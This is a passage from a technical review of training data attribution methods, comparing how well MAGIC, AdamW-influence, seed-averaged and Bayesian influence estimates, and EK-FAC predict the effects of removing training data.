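Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE aims to minimise the total squared error over the scores, so it concentrates on predictions with large scores. SPELL rescales the predictions to give them equal importance, which suits the LDS because the LDS is an average over predictions. Chen and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The table gives SPELL's average LDS over 500 predictions.

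| Data | Share removed | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (exact MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| TinyStories | 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| TinyStories | 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.996 |

Using a tenth as many passes gives an LDS about 60% below the exact method's in the last two rows and more than 60% below it in the others. Measuring 50 predictions individually and estimating the rest from them does even worse, with an LDS of 0.22 on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the images are removed. Even with 500 passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 predictions, SPELL's LDS averages only about 0.70.

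MAGE shows why a small total error can be misleading. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL, but its LDS was only 0.34. In a larger set of 1,000 predictions, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squared scores. MAGE reproduced those scores almost perfectly but recovered little information about the quarter with the smallest scores, even though exact MAGIC predicted that quarter well, with an LDS of 0.88.

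Chen and colleagues compared their methods only with other ways of choosing the mixtures, not with TRAK or ordinary influence functions, which need about the same compute however many predictions there are. So it remains unclear which approach is best for someone who has hundreds of predictions to explain and can run only 50 passes.

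## How learning rate and run length limit the prediction

Even with an exact derivative, how well a linear approximation predicts the effect of removing data depends on the learning rate and on how many training steps follow the removal. Deng and colleagues measured both effects on runs of fewer than 100 steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) computed derivatives through a run of 30,518 steps and through much shorter stretches of training.

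### Removing an example from one update

Deng and colleagues leave an example out of a single update and repeat the rest of the run with the same batches. They then compare the predicted and actual changes in loss on validation examples. Because nothing else differs between the two runs, they can sort the errors by source:

- Config-level error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that ran, such as another optimiser or learning-rate schedule.
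- Algorithm-level error comes from the approximations that make the calculation affordable, mainly the straight line.
- System-level error comes from rounding and from graphics processors that don't repeat a calculation exactly. It affects the rerun as well as the prediction.

The largest config-level error came from the optimiser. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. If g is the batch gradient, each step updates them as

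m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. After correcting both averages for having started at zero, it moves the parameter by −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate, apart from weight decay and a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In plain gradient descent, leaving out an example immediately moves the parameters by η times its share of the gradient. AdamW can delay this effect. Suppose the gradient of a single parameter is 2 at every step, example k supplies half of it at the first step, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The first step has length η because the bias-corrected m and √v are both 2. Without example k they are both 1, so the step still has length η and the parameter does not shift, although the formula for plain gradient descent predicts a shift of η. The removal does change the running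 averages m and v, which makes the second step 4.2% shorter and the third 2.6% shorter. The total shift after three steps is about 0.07η.

AdamW-influence, the correction that Deng and colleagues propose, reduces the example's contribution to the gradient and follows the resulting changes in θ, m and v together. The recursion resembles the one for plain gradient descent, but it tracks three numbers per parameter and needs about three times the memory and computation. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) derives a similar recursion. In its tests on quadratic losses, a disturbance to the parameters had its largest effect about 6 steps later, one to m about 16 steps later, and one to v about 26.

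Algorithm-level error remains even with the right optimiser. In the one-parameter example, the exact derivative predicts that the second step becomes 0.7% longer, but it actually becomes 4.2% shorter. The prediction is wrong because halving a gradient is too large a change for a linear approximation to be accurate.

### Smaller steps and shorter runs

The next table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects for four models that Deng and colleagues trained with AdamW. They trained a perceptron and a convolutional network on 10% of MNIST, GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on instructions and responses.

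| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Perceptron | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| Perceptron | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
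| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better than SGD-influence in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with plain gradient descent instead, SGD-influence did better, so the advantage comes from matching the influence method to the optimiser used in training.

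The good results at small learning rates are less useful than they look. The perceptron trained for 78 steps, and AdamW moves each parameter by at most about η per step. At η = 10⁻⁵, no parameter could move by much more than 0.0008, so the network probably learned little. Deng and colleagues wanted a well-trained perceptron for their main data-selection experiment, so they used η = 10⁻³, where the correlation was only 0.205.

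Longer runs also made the predictions worse, especially at high learning rates. GPT-2 trained for 48 steps on 512 passages of 256 tokens, and for 96 steps on 1,024 passages.

| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.672 | 0.327 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.810 | 0.785 |

Prediction accuracy also depended on when in a run the examples were removed. On MNIST, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in the last few batches almost perfectly at all three learning rates, but did worse on earlier batches.

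Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear prediction of the parameters, but their implementation also makes other approximations. It replaces each Hessian with an average of products of gradients and, for every model except the perceptron, tracks only a random subset of the parameters. The recursion multiplies the Hessian by the learning rate η, so a smaller η also reduces the error from a poor Hessian. Lowering the learning rate therefore can't separate that error from the error of the linear prediction.

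For the convolutional network trained with plain gradient descent, the correlation for SGD-influence was 0.81 at a learning rate of 10⁻³ but only about 0.6 at every rate from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁶. The straight-line approximation should become more accurate as the learning rate falls, so something else must have limited the correlation, perhaps the other approximations or rounding noise in very small effects.

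To isolate the error from assuming a linear response, Liu and Li changed one batch's gradient by a fraction α of a fixed amount. If the response is smooth, this error should be proportional to α², so the error as a fraction of the effect should be proportional to α. In a small network with smooth activation functions, the measured exponent of α stayed at 2.00 for all 12 steps. In a ReLU network, it fell from 2.02 after one step to 1.12 after 12, as more units were on in one run but off in the other. With an exponent near 1, making the change smaller barely improves the relative accuracy of the prediction.

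They also proved that each later step multiplies the accumulated error by the same matrix as the effect, so training that amplifies an example's effect also amplifies the error in predicting it. On language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the straight-line prediction had the right sign for the largest effect in 65 of 72 cases, but those tests followed only eight steps.

### Estimating the error without retraining

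Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of the straight-line error that needs only the original run. If s is the predicted parameter shift at some step, the error that this step adds to parameter i is roughly proportional to

η[‖s‖²/√vᵢ + (Hs)ᵢ²/vᵢ].

The first term reflects the changing curvature of the loss and would exist for any optimiser. The second comes from AdamW's division by √v. Summing the errors over all steps gives the estimate for the whole run, and requires one extra product of H with a vector per step.

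The Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual sizes of the error was 0.83 to 0.89 across 4,992 training examples for the two MNIST networks, each at two learning rates. Part of this correlation is probably due to timing, because errors have more steps to accumulate when an example is removed early. The estimated error also grows with the square of the predicted shift, so it tends to be largest for the most influential examples. Someone who discards every example with a large estimated error might therefore discard the influential examples they want to find.

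To choose training data, Deng and colleagues drew 64 images at each step and kept the 32 that they predicted would most reduce validation loss K steps later. A larger K captures more of an image's later effect, but the prediction is less accurate because error grows with time. Among K = 2, 5, 10 and 25, the best choice for the perceptron was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 was the largest value they tried, the best K at 10⁻⁴ may be higher.

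Selecting data during training generally did as well as or better than scoring it over a complete run and then retraining. When Llama 3.2-1B trained on half of a set of instructions, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) was 1.89 with selection during training at K = 2 and 1.96 with scores from a complete run. SGD-influence, also applied during training, gave 2.03. These experiments compared influence methods only with one another, so they don't show how much any of them improves on random selection.

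### When the derivative overflows

Lee and colleagues tested a much longer run, in which a model acquired a new skill. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, separate facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. The training data included multiply-then-add problems but no add-then-multiply problems. They then tested the models on 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

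They used MAGIC to differentiate the loss on test problems through all 30,518 steps of the 86M run. As the calculation moved backwards through training, the length of the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. The largest number that the 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Starting from a length of 1, the derivative passes this limit after

ln(3.4 × 10³⁸)/ln(1.004) ≈ 22,200 steps

at the lower rate, or about 17,800 steps at the higher one. The scores for the first 8,300 to 12,700 steps of training would then overflow, which is 27% to 42% of the run. In fact 44.7% of the scores were not finite, as one would expect if the growth rate was 0.5% and the initial length was about 95.

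With growth of 0.5% per step, 64-bit numbers would not overflow until about 142,000 steps, but the prediction would still be wrong. The largest finite score was already 5.5 × 10³⁰, which is the predicted change in loss from removing one block of 512 tokens. Retraining without that block would change the loss by far less. As in the double well, a derivative can be correct and still be useless for predicting the effect of a removal.

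Lee and colleagues also tried clipping, which shrinks the derivative whenever its length exceeds a limit. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure comes from just 12 retrained models, and the usual 95% interval around 0.217 runs from about −0.41 to 0.70, so the ranking could still be moderately good. Clipping also changes what the scores mean, because each time it shrinks the derivative, it shrinks the scores of all earlier blocks but not those of later blocks.

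MAGIC relies on smooth training, so Lee and colleagues tried to make training smoother by raising the constant inside AdamW's square root. With the constant at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 in the ordinary run. They found no setting that both let the model learn arithmetic and kept the full-run scores stable.

### Windows of 100 steps

Predictions were far better over much shorter stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training the 152M model from four checkpoints for 100 steps each, on blocks it had not yet seen. They then repeated the 100 steps 48 times from each checkpoint, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time.

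| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over eight test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

Comparing gradients at the starting checkpoint gave only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two windows where it was tested. The exact derivative did worst when the model had just begun to solve the problems. With 48 subsets, that dip is probably not sampling noise, but all four windows come from one training run, so another run might not show it.

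These scores rank small changes in loss. Removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by about 0.1% of its value in the first window and 1.1% in the last two. The scores are therefore weak evidence of which data the model needed to learn the skill.

Tests on the 86M model show how quickly the predictions can fail.

| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90–0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
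| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

Comparing the first and last rows exaggerates the effect of run length, because the batch size also changes. The LDS was only 0.08 with 64 blocks per step, but a smaller batch also means more steps for the same amount of data. Lee and colleagues never ran the 86M model for 100 steps with 512 blocks per step, which would have helped separate the two factors. The batch size was constant when the LDS fell between 200 and 400 steps, although the longer window also processed more data.

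Overflow can't explain that drop, because the straight-line prediction failed long before the numbers became too large to store. If the derivative grew as fast as in the full run, it would become only about six times as large over 400 steps.

### Comparing runs of different lengths

The prediction doesn't fail at a fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.91 on a ResNet-9 trained for 2,000 steps. A comparison of AdamW runs shows that it doesn't fail at a fixed integrated learning rate either. The table multiplies each run's highest learning rate by its number of steps, which gives an upper bound on the integrated learning rate.

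| Run | Steps | Learning rate | Product | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 92M language model | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.995 |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 | 96 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0010 | 0.785 |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 | 96 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0096 | 0.327 |
| Lee and colleagues, 152M windows | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.020 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues, 86M window | 400 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.080 | −0.08 |

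Predictions were much better for the 152M windows than for the worse GPT-2 run, even though the windows had twice the integrated learning rate. One likely reason is that MAGIC uses exact derivatives, whereas AdamW-influence approximates them. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared exact and approximate methods on the same GPT-2 fine-tuning run, using 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, and SOURCE, which is approximate, had 0.387.

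The correlations also measure different things. Deng and colleagues ranked single examples, each missing from one update, while the LDS ranks random groups missing from the whole window. Deng and colleagues' language-model figures come from five runs and 50 removed examples per run. If the schedule was as they describe, their Llama runs were so short that they ended while the learning rate was still warming up. Lee and colleagues removed many more blocks at a time but used one seed for most windows.

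Both studies kept the starting state and the order of the data fixed. Within each window, everything the model learned before the checkpoint is also held fixed, so good predictions in four windows don't amount to a prediction for the whole run. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* makes a similar compromise for larger models, choosing data by differentiating through segments of training instead of the full run.

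### Rankings that do not carry over

A ranking that is accurate for one run may be useless for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows of the 86M model that differed only in batch size, optimiser or the constant in AdamW's square root. The Spearman correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

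This may be another reason why selecting data during training worked well for Deng and colleagues. Scores computed during training apply to the run in progress, while scores from a complete run have to apply to a new run on a different selection of data. The shorter horizon may therefore be only part of the advantage of a small K over a complete run.

Results were more consistent for the four formats than for individual blocks. In the 152M window where the skill first appeared, worked examples were 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and 2.4 times as common among the most harmful 5%. Separate arithmetic facts were also overrepresented at both ends. Similar patterns appeared across seeds and training settings, even though the individual blocks at each end changed.

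To find out which formats the model needed, Lee and colleagues removed each of the four in turn and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, with three seeds. Without worked examples in the training data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 126 without the separate facts, compared with 148 after the same number of random blocks were removed. Removing the code or the descriptions in words made little difference. Ranking the formats by the effect of removing them gave the same order as ranking them by overrepresentation among the most helpful blocks, but two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24. Worked examples were the only format that matched the test problems, so removing them may have deprived the model of practice with the format as well as the arithmetic.

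## Retraining with a different random seed

Two training runs on identical data usually produce different models. Training starts from random parameters, processes batches in a random order, and often crops or flips images at random. A random seed fixes these choices, but not the rounding differences that graphics processors introduce. If someone removes one example and retrains with a new seed, the measured change combines the effect of the removal with the effect of the new seed, and the seed's effect can be much larger.

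### How many runs it takes to detect a small effect

Suppose the loss on a test example varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and removing training example k raises the average loss across seeds by 0.1σ. With one run that includes k and one that doesn't, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of √2σ, so it has the right sign only 53% of the time.

With m runs on each dataset, all with independent seeds, the standard error of the difference between the averages is σ√(2/m). A two-sided z-test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of dσ if

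m = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d².

For d = 0.1, this is about 1,570 runs with the example and 1,570 without it. The test assumes that σ is known and equal for both datasets, and that the averages are roughly normal. An effect of 0.01σ would take about 157,000 runs of each kind. One example has a weight of 1/n, so its effect tends to shrink as 1/n, and the number of runs needed then grows as n². Removing ten similar examples whose effects add up would cut the number of runs by a factor of 100.

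Using the same seeds for both datasets can also reduce the number of runs needed. If ρ is the correlation between the two losses from the same seed, the test needs m(1 − ρ) pairs of runs, which is about 157 for ρ = 0.9 and d = 0.1. The tests of MAGIC went further and fixed every random choice. But if removing the example is enough to make the two runs diverge, ρ is close to zero and pairing hardly helps.

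### How small a change separates two runs

Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same initialisation, batches and augmentation, and changed the parameters of one network once. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of parameters. A loss barrier is a rise in the loss above the values expected from the two ends. Changing the initial parameters by 0.01% of their size reliably produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single initial weight. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

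Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and wider, shallower networks all made training more stable. Even a wide network whose learning rate rose slowly diverged from its copy after a change at the start of training. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but more pre-training did not always help. On two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

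Ordinary randomness in the batches has a similar effect. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the copies with different batch orders and augmentation. When they made the copies at initialisation, the error partway between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a small one for MNIST. This barrier disappeared when they made the copies after 3% of training for ResNet-20, or after 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training the CIFAR-10 copies for the full length after the split made no difference, so the shorter remaining training time does not explain the result.

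Retraining from the start without example k may put the other examples in different batches, even with the same seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that removing one example while keeping the batch size fixed can change when all the others appear in training. Setting the example's weight to zero avoids this, but still changes the early updates.

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the parameters nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, so the roughly exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured is not a general rule.

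### Distance in parameters and difference in predictions

Two models can make the same predictions even when their parameters are far apart and there is a loss barrier between them. For example, a model that predicts y = abx makes the same predictions with (a, b) = (1, 4) as with (4, 1), although these settings are 4.2 apart. Halfway between them, at (2.5, 2.5), it predicts 6.25x instead of 4x. If 4x is correct, both original settings are perfect, but the loss is higher at the midpoint.

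The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave alike. In the experiments by Frankle and colleagues, ResNet-20 copies that split after 3% of training had no barrier between them, but the distance between them at the end was still more than half the distance the network travels during training. Copies that split early enough to have a barrier between them also disagreed on about as many images as copies that split later and had none.

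Hidden units can also swap places without changing a network's output. To test whether this explained the barriers, Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could. This did not lower the barriers, although a better matching method might have. The networks' internal representations also differed more after earlier and larger changes, which suggests that they had learned different functions. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, barriers were higher when the networks' parameters were farther apart, but fine-tuned language models showed little or no such relation.

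σ is therefore more useful than the distance between parameters for measuring an example's effect on a prediction. If every seed gives almost the same prediction, the effect can be easy to measure even though the parameters are far apart.

### Noise in the measured effects

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets: 150 training images of three digits from MNIST, and 500 training images from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained a small convolutional network ten times with the image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They used a t-test to check whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values. A high value means that the effect is hard to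 distinguish from noise.

| Data | What varied | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialisation | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

Changing the initialisation caused more noise than changing the batch order, and larger models were noisier. With the initialisation fixed, the average p-value for retraining on MNIST rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the network had a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA. The cosine between two images' gradients was much more stable than the effect of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as overconfidence, because a stable score can't be an accurate estimate of an effect that varies from run to run.

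The p-values are hard to interpret. If removal had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 is too high, possibly because the runs with and without an image shared their initialisations, while the test compared every model trained on one dataset with every model trained on the other. The test also treated these 2,500 comparisons as independent, which would make the p-values too low, because the comparisons came from only ten runs on each dataset. The table is therefore more useful for comparing settings than for deciding which effects are real.

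Nguyen and colleagues also compared the average influence estimates with the average effects of retraining, and found no correlation for any method they tested. Ten runs may have been too few to detect one. With independent seeds, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of 0.45σ, which would hide most small effects.

They recommend using attribution only for pairs of training and test examples whose effect is large compared with the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments. Influence estimates are meant to avoid retraining, so finding these pairs should not require it. Computing the estimates on several full-data models and checking how much they vary might work with less compute, because pairs with noisy estimates also tended to have noisy retraining effects.

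Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but still valid. They trained 500 networks on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For each of four training examples, they trained another 500 networks without it, using independently chosen seeds. They used unrolled differentiation to predict the retrained output on one test input. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual networks but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds.

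A small effect hidden by noise would produce this pattern. But the correlation of 0.9 is based on only four removed examples, and the usual 95% confidence interval for four points runs from about −0.45 to almost 1. The experiment shows that averaging can reveal an effect, but it is weak evidence of how accurately the method ranks examples in general.

### Influence as a change in distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. An example's influence is then the difference between the distribution of outputs with the example and the distribution without it. They propose three ways to measure this difference:

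- Mean influence is the difference between the average outputs.
- Variance influence is the increase in the variance of the outputs when the example is removed.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally large sets of numbers, one can sort both sets, pair the numbers in order, and take the root mean square of the differences.

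Suppose training with three seeds gives outputs of 4, 5 and 6. Without example A, the same seeds give 5, 6 and 7, and without example B, they give 2, 5 and 8.

| Removed example | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5.33 | 1.63 |

Mean influence ranks A first, while the other two measures rank B first. Someone who wants a model with reproducible predictions would care about B, but an average over seeds would miss it.

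One way to predict the new distribution without retraining is to train several models on all the data and add each model's response to the removal, divided by n, to its parameters. These shifts can differ between models, so they can change the variance of the outputs as well as the mean. The variance grows if removing an example raises the output of models where it was already high and lowers it where it was low.

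One experiment on UCI Concrete removed a random 10% of the examples and compared 50 predicted models with 50 retrained ones. The retrained models' outputs were closer to the predicted models' outputs than to the original ones, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance. In an artificial regression with one input, the example with the largest Wasserstein influence was not the one with the largest mean influence. Removing it changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more variable.

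On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal would lower the variance of an output but hardly change its mean. Retraining confirmed the prediction. But in a broader test on random subsets, influence functions did not predict the changes in variance successfully, and only unrolled differentiation did.

In the same test, the choice of measure changed which subsets ranked highest. For each test input, 20 subsets were ranked by the effect of retraining on them. On average, the top two by the size of the mean effect overlapped with the top two by Wasserstein influence by 47% on Concrete and 54% on MNIST. Their overlap with the top two by variance influence was 8% and 11%, about the 10% expected by chance.

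Averaging influence estimates over seeds also helped in practice. For ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed either 5,000 images chosen separately for each seed or one shared set chosen by the average estimate over all ten. Retraining without the shared set gave the larger average gain in accuracy. If the estimates had been accurate for each seed, choosing images separately should have worked at least as well. Averaging may have cancelled errors in the individual estimates, which would also be a reason not to rely on an estimate from one model.

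### A limit theorem without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that the response from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training continues, apart from a component in flat directions. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches. It makes six assumptions:

1. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of example k are bounded and Lipschitz.
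2. The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with η = 1/t at step t.
3. The parameters and the response stay bounded during training.
4. At every local minimum, the gradient of example k has no component in directions where the Hessian's eigenvalue is zero.
5. The nonzero eigenvalues at these minima stay above some fixed positive number.
6. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, started close enough to the minima, converges to them uniformly and fast enough that its distance from the end point, added up over time, stays bounded.

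None of these assumptions requires the loss to be convex. If the run converges to a local minimum θ* rather than a saddle point, the response approaches H⁺∇ℓ_k plus a vector in the flat directions. H⁺, the pseudoinverse of H, inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. The extra vector depends on the path of training and may never converge. The fourth assumption is needed because a constant push in a flat direction would make the response grow without limit.

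They tested the theorem on UCI Concrete with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. Late in training, the predictions from influence functions and unrolled differentiation correlated at about 0.9, and smaller learning rates made them agree more closely. The flat component made almost no difference to the predicted outputs. The results support the theorem, but the test compared the two estimates with each other, not with retraining.

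The theorem concerns an infinitely small change in an example's weight. Removing the example can make a run end at a different minimum, as in the double well and the three-parameter regression, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either estimate will predict a single retraining run.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the right average over many runs. Suppose half of all seeds give an output of 1 and the other half give −1. Removing an example lowers every output by 0.001 and also moves one run in a thousand from near 1 to near −1. The average falls by about 0.003, but influence functions predict a fall of only 0.001 because they account only for changes within each model's own valley. The theorem applies to almost every individual run, but the rare runs near a boundary between valleys can change enough to shift the average.

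A second theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues concerns the whole distribution of trained parameters. They model training as a random draw that strongly favours parameters with low loss, and show that shifting each draw by the influence function is close to the best small, smooth shift. But the theorem assumes that the loss on the removed example is the same at every global minimum, which excludes cases where some minima fit the example better than others and removing it makes those minima less likely.

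### Covariances instead of an inverse Hessian

If trained models are draws from a distribution, influence can be calculated from the way losses vary together across the draws. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* gives each θ a probability proportional to exp(−Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ)), where wᵢ is the weight of example i and is normally 1. Differentiating the average test loss with respect to w_k gives

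−(E[ℓ_test ℓ_k] − E[ℓ_test]E[ℓ_k]) = −Cov(ℓ_test, ℓ_k),

where E is an average over the distribution. Reducing w_k from 1 to 0 should therefore change the average test loss by about Cov(ℓ_test, ℓ_k). If θ values that fit example k badly also fit the test example badly, the covariance is positive and example k is helpful.

For the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, this distribution is normal with mean 4 and variance 1/5. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 10 is −1.2, the same as the influence estimate, but removing the 10 actually shifts the average by −1.5. Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance therefore doesn't remove the error caused by linear extrapolation.

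For a neural network, the method samples only near the trained parameters θ_s. It adds −(γ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖² to the exponent, takes gradient steps with random noise, and records the training and test losses as it samples. It never computes a Hessian, so it can be used even when the Hessian is singular. If the distribution is approximately normal, the leading term of their covariance is the damped influence estimate with λ = γ/n. Further terms include some effects of curvature in the individual losses, which the usual formula ignores.

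On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the covariance method predicted retraining about as well as EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian one layer at a time. It was slightly better than EK-FAC with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones. The LDS in this experiment can't be compared with the usual LDS, because the paper's formula ranks test images for each retrained model instead of ranking retrained models for each test image. On a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the covariance method scored 0.110 even after a wide search of settings, while EK-FAC scored 0.221 and a plain comparison of gradients scored 0.198.

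The paper attributes the poor result to difficulties with sampling. More samples reduce the error in principle, but samples from short runs of noisy gradient descent may not represent the intended distribution. The user must also choose γ and a temperature, which controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss. These choices change the quantity being estimated, and there is no established way to make them. The choices used on CIFAR-10 correspond to λ = 50 in the leading term, 5,000 times the damping of 0.01 that Koh and Liang used.

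Sampling near one trained model also misses other minima that different seeds might reach. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with five seeds, the covariance method and EK-FAC agreed closely within each seed, but both methods' scores varied substantially between seeds.

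## Language models trained on large text collections

Pre-training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers rarely repeat it to learn what one document contributed. Instead, they use influence functions to rank training documents by their effect on a chosen output, and read the documents at the top. They usually claim that these documents helped the model produce the output. Studies have tested such claims by three different standards:

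- **Retrieval:** the top documents contain relevant text, such as a statement of the fact that the model recalled.
- **Prediction:** the scores match what happens when someone removes documents and trains again. MAGIC meets this standard for fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-2B.
- **Editing:** removing or adding the selected documents changes the model's behaviour more than the same edit with other documents.

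A method can find the documents that state a fact without predicting the effect of removing them. Suppose a thousand web pages give the year in which a library opened. A text search finds all of them, but removing any one page changes almost nothing, because the model still learns the year from the other 999. An accurate influence function would therefore give each page a score near zero. A method can also choose useful documents to remove when editing a model, even if it predicts their individual effects poorly. If only half of the 300 documents it selects have any effect, removing all 300 can still change the model more than removing 300 random ones.

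### Approximating the curvature of a large model

In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*). The largest model in earlier work with influence functions had 300 million. They estimated how much one extra copy of a 512-token training sequence would raise the log-probability of a given response. To first order, removing a copy would lower the log-probability by the same amount.

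The estimate uses the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, G + λI. For 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, avoids writing it out:

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own block of G and the entries linking different layers are zero.
2. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient of the weights on one token is the product of two vectors: the inputs, a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, s. Assume that a and s are statistically independent. Two small matrices then determine the whole block: A, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of ssᵀ.
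3. Combine each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S to get MP directions in the layer's parameter space. Measure the curvature in each direction as the average squared gradient along it, instead of using the value that independence implies.
4. To multiply a vector by (G + λI)⁻¹, split it into these directions, divide each component by its measured curvature plus λ, and recombine them.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the exact block has 1.6 × 10¹³ entries, while EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers.

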